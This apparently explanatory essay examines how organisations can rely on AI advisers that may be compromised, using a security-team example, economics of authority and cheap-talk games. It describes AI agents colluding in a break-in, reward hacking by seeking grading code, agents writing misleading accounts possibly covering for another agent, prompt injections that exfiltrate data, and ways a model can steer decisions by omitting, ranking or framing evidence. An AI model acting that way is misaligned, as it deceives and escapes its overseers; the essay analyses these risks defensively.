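# Relying on an AI Adviser That May Be Compromised

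## One model in two roles, and three meanings of "trusted"

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to interpret and produce language. Organizations at first used such models mainly to answer questions, for example by summarizing a contract, explaining an error message or comparing two suppliers. Many now also give the same model accounts and software to operate, so it can place the order or change the setting it has just recommended. Organizations depend on the model's judgment in both uses, but a model can serve aims that its users do not share, and no available test rules this out. An organization may therefore need advice from the same system it has to guard against.

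In the *adviser role*, a model informs, recommends, summarizes or explains, and a person decides. In the *actor role*, it makes changes itself, through tools, accounts or code. The *model* is the trained network that turns input into output. A *tool* is an interface through which that output reaches something outside the conversation, such as a file system, a mail account or a command line. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools and reading the results before continuing.

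*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, distinguishes language models that passively answer questions from agentic systems that act in the world. This distinction fairly described the products of early 2025, but it fits poorly when one model answers a question and runs a command within the same minute. The two roles are therefore better understood as uses of a model than as kinds of model.

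### The network example

A company's security team might use one model for three jobs. The model reads the logs, which are machines' records of logins, connections and running programs. It recommends which machines to isolate, or cut off from the rest of the network so that an intruder can't get any further. It also isolates some machines itself.

The team limits what the model may do on its own by how much harm a mistake would do. The model may isolate an employee's laptop on its own at any hour, because the employee can borrow another. Only the analyst on duty may isolate a server, because the servers run payroll, orders and email. For servers, the model sends a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons. The model is therefore an actor for laptops and an adviser for servers, using the same logs and the same training in both roles.

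The model's omissions also act as advice. An analyst who gets a list of three suspicious servers will assume the others are fine, even though the model made no recommendation about them.

If the model serves the intruder, it could isolate the security staff's laptops at a critical moment, or it could leave the infected server off the list. Isolating the laptops would leave a record that somebody could question the next morning, while omitting the server would look like an ordinary mistake, since judgments about logs are often wrong.

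### The break-in at Hugging Face

The concern is practical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed.

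The investigation afterwards is as useful an example of the adviser role as the attack is of the actor role. METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words long. It gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Sol agents had taken part in the break-in, though another model had driven it. The analysis came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could and, by their own account, had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent. They noticed no lies, but they could not rule out that Sol had lied and were not confident that they would have caught it. They relied on Sol anyway because they judged that a similar investigation without AI help would have been completely infeasible in the time.

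### Four ways a model can be compromised

A model is *compromised* when it serves aims other than those of the people it works for. It need not be malicious or have intentions like a person's. Martin and Mercer discuss a model that traded on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager, and they hold that this and similar cases can be explained without a human-like intent to deceive. For the company with the network, whether the model "meant" to overlook a server matters much less than whether its mistakes favor an aim the company does not share.

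Training can produce such a lean even if nobody intends it. Developers reward a model for output that scores well, and the model may learn to raise its score in ways they didn't intend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. It found that elaborate forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or for the code that graded the task, had become more frequent during the run, and that training had then reinforced them. The company concludes only that this *may* have contributed to the later behavior, which is about as much as a retrospective review of one run can support. Similarly, if the developer of the model in the network example had rewarded it for closing alerts quickly, the model might have learned to dismiss them as false alarms.

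An outsider can also steer a sound model through what it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, analyzes eleven attacks on real products, including several prompt injections. In one, an instruction hidden in a document or website was saved to the long-term memory of the ChatGPT desktop app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, even if the user had closed the page weeks before. In another, an instruction hidden in a code file led a programming agent to read secret keys and send them to an outsider.

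Logs pose a problem here because the intruder writes part of them. A log may record the user name from a failed login word for word, so an intruder can use that field to address text to the investigator. Such text can also come from another AI agent. OpenAI reports that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

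A more direct route is tampering. Someone with access to the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) or to the software around it can alter the model directly, and someone who can slip poisoned examples into the training data can alter it indirectly. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave differently from a certain date onward. Further training meant to make the models safe did not remove all the deception. Because the researchers built these models for the experiment, the result is evidence that such a trigger can survive correction, but not that anyone has planted one in a commercial product. In the network example, a model with a similar trigger would read logs correctly except where one particular address appears in them.

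The supplier is the remaining source of foreign aims, and it shapes its model as part of its ordinary business. In 2026 two American courts considered when a customer may treat this as a security risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prohibited the US Department of War from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted the prohibitions removed. When Anthropic refused, the Department designated the company a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its systems.

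On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the statute covers the risk that any person may sabotage an information-technology product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over a current overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Department "reasonably feared" a manipulation of Claude's design.

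The judges disagreed about whether motive mattered. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the majority considered what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, read the law as directed at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. Someone who depends on a model has reason to take both views seriously. A customer who needs a function lacks it whether the supplier withheld it on principle or out of hostility. But a customer can read a restriction in a contract and plan around it, which is impossible with a hidden one. By the definition above, a model that follows its supplier's published limits against its user's wishes is compromised from that user's standpoint, so "compromised" should imply little blame.

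A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different statute. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that designation unlawful, in part as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. According to the order, it was undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system. Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy there by technical means or directly see what the Department did with the model. If so, its influence came from training the model before delivery and from whatever it might build into a later version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges at the appeal hearing in May had also raised the unpredictability of AI tools, a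 concern about the technology that applies to every supplier. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

Much of this litigation concerned a model that might refuse to do something, which a user would notice. Influence on advice would be harder to see. If the maker of the company's model also sold security software, the model might find that software at fault slightly less often than it should, and a user couldn't detect this from any single recommendation.

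Honest error differs from all of these. Language models hallucinate, which means they state plausible falsehoods as confidently as they state truths. Martin and Mercer regard this as inherent in how the models work, so developers can reduce it but not remove it. An honest model's errors can be frequent, and they can be systematic, as when it handles one brand of server badly, but they do not adapt to anyone's purposes. The security team can therefore test an honest model on a sample of old incidents and usefully estimate how often it will fail next month, as long as next month's incidents resemble the old ones. The estimate may be worthless for a compromised model, because it can answer every test case correctly and still mislead the team about the one server that matters.

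You can seldom tell from one piece of bad advice which sort it is. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, with an innocuous description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode for METR failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR considers its analysis substantially misleading. A second Sol agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first had, if anything, made too much of it, since the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents. METR saw no outright lie in either account and had no specific evidence of intent. Sol often adopted the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about, which would be enough to explain both accounts, but so would a wish to protect a fellow agent.

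### Three meanings of "trusted"

The California court observed that once the government had given up its claim about backdoor access, "trust" was the only remaining ground specific to Anthropic. Arguments about AI systems often depend on this word, which specialists in different fields use to mean different things.

In security engineering, a *trusted component* is a part whose failure can break the system's security policy, whether or not the part is reliable. Engineers call these parts together the trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small because every part in it has to work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places in this base the operating system, the mechanisms that isolate programs from one another, the policy itself and the reference monitor, a mechanism outside the model that checks every action against the policy. The paper leaves out the model, which it treats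 as an "untrusted component", and makes no assumptions about how well the model resists manipulation or how it behaves. It neither assumes nor rules out that a given model is misaligned, and requires that the system's security not depend on whether it is.

In ordinary usage, trust is an attitude. Martin and Mercer define it as a psychological state, the intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behavior. They distinguish it from *trustworthiness*, the extent to which someone or something deserves that attitude. People can trust someone who is untrustworthy, as most victims of fraud do.

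In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. To trust is to depend on another's good will, so a person who trusts can be betrayed, while one who merely relies can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbors, who could set their clocks by his daily walk, would have been inconvenienced if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have let them down. Reliance can also outlast trust, as when shoppers stop believing in the good will of strangers and count on the guards at the door instead. The analyst in the network example may rely on the model much as one relies on a smoke detector, with no thought of its good will. The company doesn't need to settle whether a model could have good will, because unchecked reliance exposes the payroll server just as much as trust does.

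A narrower meaning comes from research on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they work against their users. In this field, a *trusted model* is one that its developers judge unlikely to be plotting, often because it is too weak to plot well. An *untrusted model* is one for which they cannot make that judgment. The label is based on the developers' judgment, which can be wrong. In AI control tests, a weaker, trusted model often monitors a stronger, untrusted one.

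A model can easily be trusted in one sense but not another. The analyst may completely trust a model that the developers have classed as untrusted. Control researchers may class a weak model as trusted, but if nothing depends on it, it isn't part of anyone's trusted computing base.

### How much of the contradiction is verbal

The apparent contradiction in a company both trusting and distrusting its model partly disappears once the meanings of "trusted" are separated. A component can be trusted in the sense that its failure would break the security policy, and untrusted in the sense that nobody can vouch for its aims. A system with such a component is badly built, because its security depends on a part that nobody can vouch for.

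A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy. A person with authority acts on the model's advice without checking it, so the model is a trusted component even if the company calls it untrusted. Each step of this argument needs testing against the case of the payroll server.

The definition is relative to a policy, so the argument can fail under some policies. Suppose the company's policy is that no server leaves the network without an analyst's approval. The model recommends isolating the payroll server on false grounds, the analyst approves, and employees aren't paid on Friday. This doesn't violate the policy, because an authorized person made the decision, so the model is still untrusted under the definition. If the policy instead requires the payroll server to stay connected unless an intruder is on it, the same advice leads to a violation. The argument therefore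 holds for policies that prescribe outcomes, and much less for policies that only allocate permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explicitly limits its position to the boundary at which an agent's actions take effect, and treats whether a policy captures what people really want as an open research problem. But the company adopted the approval rule to protect payroll, so it would gain little from a model that is untrusted under the rule if payroll still depends on it.

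This definition also counts the staff directory and the wall clock as trusted, since the analyst acts on them without checking them. That is acceptable, because each is trusted only within a narrow range. A wrong directory can send the analyst to the wrong colleague, whereas the model can mislead the analyst about any machine on the network and supplies reasons along with its conclusion.

The model's advice can affect the policy, which is part of the trusted computing base, as well as single decisions. If the team asks the model which laptops it should be free to isolate and copies the answer into the rules, a reference monitor will enforce the model's suggestion from then on.

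The definition can apply to more than one party, so the model may be a trusted component even though the analyst made the decision. If the analyst would have caught the false grounds, the model's failure alone could not have brought down payroll, and the system depended on the analyst's diligence. If the analyst would have approved anyway, the model's failure was sufficient. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among the weak points that a design must allow for, since a user may not understand a permission prompt and may let a malicious program through. It finds this weakness in two of its eleven attacks.

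The argument therefore depends on how much of the model's advice the analyst leaves unchecked. When the model recommends isolating a named server, the analyst can check that server's logs in perhaps twenty minutes, treating the recommendation as a lead to investigate. Reading the model's reasons is not an independent check, because they come from the source in question. The analyst may well check the logs on a quiet afternoon, but at three in the morning, with forty recommendations waiting, will probably check a few and approve the rest. The argument applies to the ones approved unchecked. Limits on authority also help, since an analyst who may isolate no more than five servers in a night can do only limited damage by following bad advice.

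None of this helps with the servers the model did not mention. No recommendation prompts the analyst to look at them, so even a diligent analyst accepts that part of the advice unchecked. Checking it would require reading the logs of every server on the network, which is the work the company brought in the model to do.

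## How advice becomes control over a decision

The company can guard against a compromised model by taking away its tools. If it revokes the model's permission to isolate laptops, the model can only write recommendations, and only a person can disconnect a laptop from the network. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines this idea for machines more intelligent than people. It uses the term *oracle* for an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

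An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. People ask questions in order to act on the answers, so a useful oracle changes the world through its readers. If an analyst disconnects whatever server the model names, the model has about as much power over the servers as it would have if it could disconnect them itself.

Removing an AI's permission to act directly still has some value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, points out that such permission affects how fast and how reversible the consequences are, and removes a chance for review beforehand. The paper adds that a reviewer needs adequate information, competence and time, as well as a practical ability to refuse. An analyst with forty recommendations waiting at three in the morning can refuse them but meets few of the other conditions.

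### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this problem in companies long before language models existed. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A board may have the right to reject executives' proposals but still approve nearly all of them. Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority depends on who knows the facts.

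In their model, a principal (she) and an agent (he) can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. Doing nothing brings each of them zero, and for each of them at least one project is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal's favorite project brings her a profit of B, and the agent's favorite brings him a benefit of b. On average, his favorite brings her αB, and hers brings him βb. The numbers α and β, both greater than 0 and at most 1, measure how well the two parties' interests agree.

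Each party then investigates. The principal learns the payoffs of all the projects with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Otherwise they learn nothing. Investigating costs them effort, written gₚ(E) and gₐ(e). The agent makes a proposal and the principal decides:

- If she knows the facts, she picks her own favorite, whatever he proposed.
- If only he knows them, he proposes his favorite. She accepts, because αB is more than zero.
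- If neither knows them, they do nothing.

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected payoffs:

Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e)

The factor (1 − E)e, which appears in both lines, is the probability that the agent knows the facts and the principal does not. In those cases the principal approves the agent's proposal, so he has real authority even though she has formal authority.

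In the network example, the team is the principal, the model is the agent, and the projects are the possible responses to an alert about a server. Suppose forty alerts come in overnight and the analyst has time to investigate eight of them, so E = 0.2. The model works out the facts in nine cases out of ten, so e = 0.9.

| Who learns the facts | Share of cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Team and model | 18% | The team chooses |
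| Team only | 2% | The team chooses |
| Model only | 72% | The model's proposal goes through |
| Neither | 8% | Nothing |

The model in effect decides 72% of the cases, although the team signs off on all of them. If we leave out the cases in which nobody knows enough to act, its share is 78%.

Taking away the model's tools can raise this figure. Suppose the model used to handle sixty laptop alerts a night on its own, and these now join the forty server alerts in the analyst's queue. If the analyst still investigates eight alerts, spread evenly across the queue, E falls to 0.08 and the model decides 83% of all cases. The analyst could keep the old figure for servers by reserving all eight checks for them, but would then have to approve the laptop alerts without investigating any. Either way, the analyst signs off on sixty more alerts a night and investigates no more than before.

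Aghion and Tirole call this condition overload. They see some benefit in it, because an employee who expects fewer interventions puts more effort into finding good projects. A language model doesn't need that incentive, so the company would lose control and get little in return.

Urgency also increases the agent's control. In a version of the model where the principal investigates only after the agent has made his proposal, she stops investigating sooner when she has less time before the decision loses its value. If α is high enough, she approves the proposal without checking it. An agent with a proposal she would dislike may therefore gain by making it late, though Aghion and Tirole note that the lateness could make her suspicious.

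The principal also has less reason to investigate when the adviser is good. The benefit to the principal of a little more investigation is proportional to (1 − αe)B, where e is the agent's knowledge. If α is 0.9, this falls from 0.55B to 0.19B as e rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The team may be right to investigate less as the model improves, but doing so increases the model's real authority.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model a company that can use an AI alongside a human employee. The employee's effort falls as the AI gets better, and they worry that people will "fall asleep at the wheel". This can leave the company worse off than with no AI. With their simplest cost function, and an employee whose interests match the company's, the company earns an amount B without an AI but only 0.75B with an AI that finds the best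 project half of the time. It earns B again only when the AI never fails. The exact figures depend on that cost function, in which the employee's effort falls one for one with the AI's ability. But their basic model also assumes that an AI that knows the facts always picks the project the company prefers, and a company that suspects its AI is compromised cannot assume this.

### When accepting the proposal is worse than doing nothing

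Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because α is positive, meaning that the agent's favorite project is on average better for the principal than no project. That assumption is plausible for a division manager who likes large budgets. It fails for a model that serves an intruder, because the response that best serves the intruder may be to disconnect payroll on payday, in which case α is negative.

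Not counting effort, a team with α = 0.9 gets 0.2B from its own knowledge and about 0.65B from the model's, for a total of 0.85B. With α = −1, it still gets 0.2B from its own knowledge but loses 0.72B by approving the model's proposals. That leaves it at −0.52B, which is worse than if it had ignored the model.

The team doesn't know the sign of α. If it knew that α was negative, it could reject any proposal it had not checked, and the model would lose its real authority. But the team sees only how past proposals turned out, and a good record cannot rule out a compromised model. Whether to follow such an adviser depends on how likely it is to be compromised and how much is at stake.

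Aghion and Tirole acknowledge part of this limit in a footnote, where they say that an uninformed principal's authority becomes entirely ineffective only because she would accept any relevant project over none. If one of the candidate projects would harm her, she can veto them all until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful one. This requires *hard* information, which she can verify as soon as she sees it, rather than *soft* information, which is only a suggestion. The team could apply this rule by refusing to isolate any server until the model has pointed to log entries that show an intrusion.

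The team's veto protects payroll from a false alarm, but it doesn't help when the model leaves an infected server off its list. Aghion and Tirole set the payoff from doing nothing at zero, but with an intruder on the network, doing nothing may be the worst choice. The team therefore cannot make itself safe just by refusing the model's recommendations more often.

In the model, an adviser can also gain by keeping the principal uninformed. Suppose he could tell her something that would let her investigate with less effort. He can expect βb if she learns the facts and eb if she doesn't, so he gains by helping her only if β is greater than e. When e is 0.9, their interests must agree very closely for helping to benefit him, and a more capable adviser would need even closer agreement.

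For a language model, β represents how well the aims it serves fit the team's, which nobody can observe directly. The team can notice whether the model helps team members investigate for themselves, for example by naming log files and search terms, or gives them only conclusions. Either behavior is weak evidence of the aims the model serves.

### Four channels of influence

Aghion and Tirole's agent influences the decision mainly by proposing a project. A model that reads logs for a security team can influence the result by recommending an action, selecting the evidence, ranking the cases, and framing what they mean.

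*Recommending* is the most visible way an adviser can gain control over a decision, and its force depends partly on the rules around it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI in healthcare, finance and management, classed a recommending system as an "assistant" where judging and overriding its output was part of the job, and as a "manager" where the institution expected people to follow the output and justify any departure. One participant in the "manager" group described the AI's recommendation as "the starting point". If a company requires analysts to give a written reason for rejecting the model's advice but not for accepting it, it shifts real authority to the model without changing any permissions.

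*Selecting evidence* means choosing which log entries the analyst sees. Suppose a server shows ten odd events, seven with harmless explanations and three that point to an intruder. A summary that quotes only the seven harmless ones contains nothing false, and the analyst can verify every line. Hard information protects against forgery but not omission, and in Aghion and Tirole's model the agent can disclose whichever payoffs he likes.

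*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that in research teams, too, whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence people see can shape a decision without having any right to approve it. According to the paper, human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and the person may take the blame for an outcome they could not control. The AI's explanations and confidence scores do not fix this by themselves.

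*Ranking* determines what gets checked when time is short. An analyst who works down from the top of the list and has time for eight checks will never reach number thirty-one. The model can therefore hide an infected server by ranking it thirty-first instead of leaving it out, and the order will look defensible the next day.

The 72% figure also no longer holds if the model ranks the alerts, because the formula assumes that the team's knowledge of a case doesn't depend on which case it is. If the model chooses the eight alerts that the team investigates, it can pick only cases where it has nothing to hide. It would then decide every alert that mattered to the intruder, even though the team still investigated a fifth of the total.

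*Framing* determines what the analyst takes the evidence to show. The model can describe the same run of failed logins as a misconfigured backup job or as somebody guessing passwords, and the analyst will open the logs with that explanation already in mind. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off on the decision.

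Park also measured how far a supplier's training fixes a model's priorities. The experiments gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta twenty business decisions with two options each, and separately asked them to rank the stakeholders in a decision. Meta's model was tested before and after the training that developers use to steer a model toward values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it good reason to, and it ranked the stakeholders differently. A user who accepts such a ranking adopts priorities that somebody else chose. The result shows that a model's framing has a source outside the organization, but not that anyone has used that framing against users, since the supplier could openly defend the values in this case.

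### Philby and the Yom Kippur warning

Intelligence agencies depend on all four channels. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would build AI co-workers into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgments. Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that such a system will have selected, ranked and framed the reporting before an analyst reads it. The analyst may then reason well from a distorted selection, and the official who reads the resulting analysis may believe it reflects what the evidence showed.

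Graves considers Kim Philby the sharpest analogy. Philby was a senior officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and spied for the Soviet Union for decades. He headed the section that worked against Soviet intelligence and later served in Washington as MI6's chief liaison with the Americans. He knew what both services suspected and which sources they valued. Graves uses two American moles, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, to show how insiders get past monitoring, but sets Philby apart because he worked at the point where information turned into judgment.

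Philby's case is an imperfect test of what advice can do by itself, because he also held high office and passed on secrets. It is hard to say how much of the damage came from his influence on what his colleagues believed. Graves describes what Philby's position allowed him to see, but doesn't identify any particular judgment that he distorted. The case is better evidence that an organization cannot correct for a compromised adviser by asking the adviser. If MI6 had wanted to know how well it was doing against Soviet spies, Philby's section would have been the natural place to ask.

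The failure of warning before the Yom Kippur War shows the effect of framing on its own much more clearly. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of their preparations, but it assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. Under this assumption, known as the *conceptzia*, neither country would attack while Egypt lacked air superiority, so any report of preparations had to have some other explanation. The Agranat Commission, the Israeli inquiry into the war, treated this frame as central to the failure.

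The warnings had reached the people who needed them, so a better selection of evidence would not obviously have helped. Likewise, giving the analyst every log on the network would not correct a mistaken assumption. No enemy planted the *conceptzia*, so the case doesn't show whether a hostile adviser could create such a belief. But an adviser may only need to exploit a belief people already hold. If the security team believes that intruders always go for customer data first, a compromised model can dismiss odd events on the payroll server as routine noise, and everyone will agree.

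### Advice that replaces one's own reasons

The power of advice also depends on how its recipient treats it. An analyst can count the model's recommendation as one reason among several, or let it replace all the others. Philosophers call the second attitude *pre-emption*, and some defend it.

The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority can help people act on reasons that already apply to them. McMyler explains in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that the authority's directives are supposed to reflect those reasons and then replace them. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not also weigh the fine against being late.

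The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this from action to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority*. On her account, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it, and this reason replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. It also doesn't depend on what the belief is, so if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski argues that this is compatible with autonomy, because people who govern their own beliefs conscientiously will sometimes have to believe on authority.

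The main argument for pre-emption concerns track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out Raz's version of it before attacking it. Suppose the analyst and the model each judge whether servers are infected. The analyst is right about 70% of them, the model is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Of every 100 servers, they will disagree on 34, and the model will be right about 27 of those. An analyst who always defers is right 90% of the time. One who weighs each disagreement and sticks to their own view in half of them, choosing no better than at random, is right only 80% of the time, so weighing seems to lower accuracy by ten points.

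Lackey answers that people can follow an expert every time without setting their own evidence aside. The analyst could give the model's word more weight than their own evidence in each case and would score the same 90%. Following the expert unless what the expert says is highly doubtful would do even better. Zagzebski allows for something similar. If a physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient may trust their belief that the dose is too high more than their belief that the physician is an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can see the absurdity only by using the very evidence that pre-emption requires them to set aside.

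In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann discusses the common intuition that we have excellent reason to doubt an expert who forecasts a rain of millstones. Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), raises a new objection to both the original theory of pre-emption and the versions modified to answer earlier objections. Hexsel defends a limited form of pre-emption, which allows a layperson to rationally disagree with an authority in some cases, and argues that it does not leave people at the mercy of predatory authorities.

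If a model may be compromised, rejecting only its outrageous advice is not enough. Bad advice about servers looks just like good advice, and "isolate server 14" will never sound as outrageous as "4,000 pills an hour." The model's 90% track record doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from ordinary nights and a compromised model may behave differently on a critical one.

McMyler observes that Zagzebski's first cases are about trusting how another person forms a belief, not what that person says. The difference hardly matters with an honest expert, but it does with a compromised model. The model may be far better than the analyst at picking out infected servers, but the analyst gets only its report, and the better the model is at the task, the better it can choose where to mislead. An analyst who accepts the report regardless of its content would have accepted the opposite report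 just as readily.

Advice from a suspect adviser is therefore safe only if the recipient weighs it. Lackey thinks we should treat all experts this way. She compares them to expert witnesses in a trial, where the jury hears experts from both sides and judges their testimony against all the evidence. But she also suggests choosing advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen, and a language model can do both even when its advice is unsound. Lackey also requires an adviser to be reliable, which the team can't establish here.

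To weigh a recommendation, an analyst also needs information from other sources. In 80% of the server cases the analyst has not learned the facts, and most of what the analyst knows about the server came from the model. Even if the analyst sincerely regards the recommendation as one piece of evidence, it will still settle the question because there is hardly any other evidence. In practice the recommendation pre-empts the analyst's own judgment, though nobody chose to defer to the model. Advice is safe to take mostly because of what the recipient knows from elsewhere. For example, an analyst who gets a recommendation to isolate the payroll server on a Friday can weigh it against the pay calendar, which the model did not write.

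The team would also have to rely on those other sources if it later found that the model was compromised. Lackey warns that people who reject an authority after long deference may have very little evidence of their own, because they never had a reason to collect any. Graves describes a related practical problem for intelligence agencies. A developer can patch a model but cannot recall an intelligence estimate, and officials who discover the distortion six months later will need to know which judgments to reopen. The company could revoke the model's access in a minute, but its staff would still believe that certain servers were clean. Unless the analysts had recorded which decisions rested on the model's advice alone, they would not know where to start rechecking.

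## When it pays to follow an adviser who may be an enemy

An analyst who has no time to check a recommendation must still follow or reject it. Game theorists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly with financial advisers and spies in mind. The simplest case is an adviser whose bias everybody knows.

### An adviser with a known bias

Suppose each alert in the network example has a severity from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The model rates the severity, and the team chooses how strongly to respond on the same scale. The team's target is a response equal to the severity. The model's supplier trained it to be cautious, so its target is 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and its target. The team knows about the bias, but only the model has access to the severity. Economists call such ratings *cheap talk* because they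 have no direct effect on either side's loss, bind nobody and can't be verified.

The model won't report exact ratings honestly here. If the team took them at face value, the model would get the response it favors by reporting a severity of 0.5 as 0.6. If the team subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the model would do best by adding 0.2. However much the team subtracts, the model gains by adding slightly more than that.

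*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that an adviser in such a game can credibly reveal only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can send at most two distinct messages, say "minor" and "serious", with the boundary between them at 0.3.

To see why, call the boundary x. The team responds to "minor" with the middle of the lower interval, x/2, and to "serious" with the middle of the upper one, (1 + x)/2. For an alert exactly at the boundary, the model must be indifferent between the two words, or it would use the wrong word for alerts just to one side. The response it favors there, x + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the team's two responses:

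x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

The solution is x = 0.3, and the team responds with 0.15 or 0.65. If the severity is 0.29, the model's preferred response is 0.39, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. The model gains nothing by exaggerating, because a report of "serious" would bring the 0.65 response, which is stronger than the one it prefers.

A third message won't fit. The derivation in Wolitzky's lecture *Cheap Talk* (2024) implies that each interval must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. With three intervals, the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2, on a scale only 1 long. According to the general formula in Utgoff's thesis, *Credible Signaling in the “Letter of Recommendation” Game* (2005), a bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, while a bias of 0.25 or more makes the advice worthless. (The thesis prints the boundary for a bias of 0.1 as 3/20,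 but its own formula gives 3/10.)

Advice limited to two messages still helps the team. Without advice, the team would always respond with 0.5, and its average squared error would be 0.083. The two messages cut this to 0.031. But if the team let the model set the response, every response would be 0.1 too strong, and the average squared error would be 0.01. When the bias is small and known, the team therefore does better to let the model act than to ask it for advice, because the vagueness of the advice causes more error than the bias would. This argument for delegation depends on the team being right about the size of the bias.

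The result also depends on the form of the question. If severity can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, a model with a bias of 0.1 can report it honestly, because even the smallest exaggeration would miss its preferred rating by more than the truth does. Wolitzky shows that honest reporting fails on the same scale if the bias is 3/16. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, find that longer conversations improve on a single message for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, so some advisers whose single rating would be worthless can still be useful this way.

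An adviser's comparison of two options can be credible even if its overall verdict is not. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants only to make a sale. The seller gains nothing by naming the worse product, so the buyer can believe the ranking, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a model whose maker sells two security programs might honestly say which is better, though not whether the company it advises needs either. Wolitzky cautions that the seller may not stay honest if it has even a slight preference between the products.

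In all these games, the listener knows the bias and corrects for it. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, discusses Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who rated stocks on a five-point scale from buy to sell. Between 1999 and 2001 he never gave an internet stock either of the two lowest ratings. Investors who knew this could have read a middling rating as a warning. Crawford points out that a theory in which everyone corrects for bias in this way cannot explain why systematic deception works.

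### One decision, with the model's loyalty unknown

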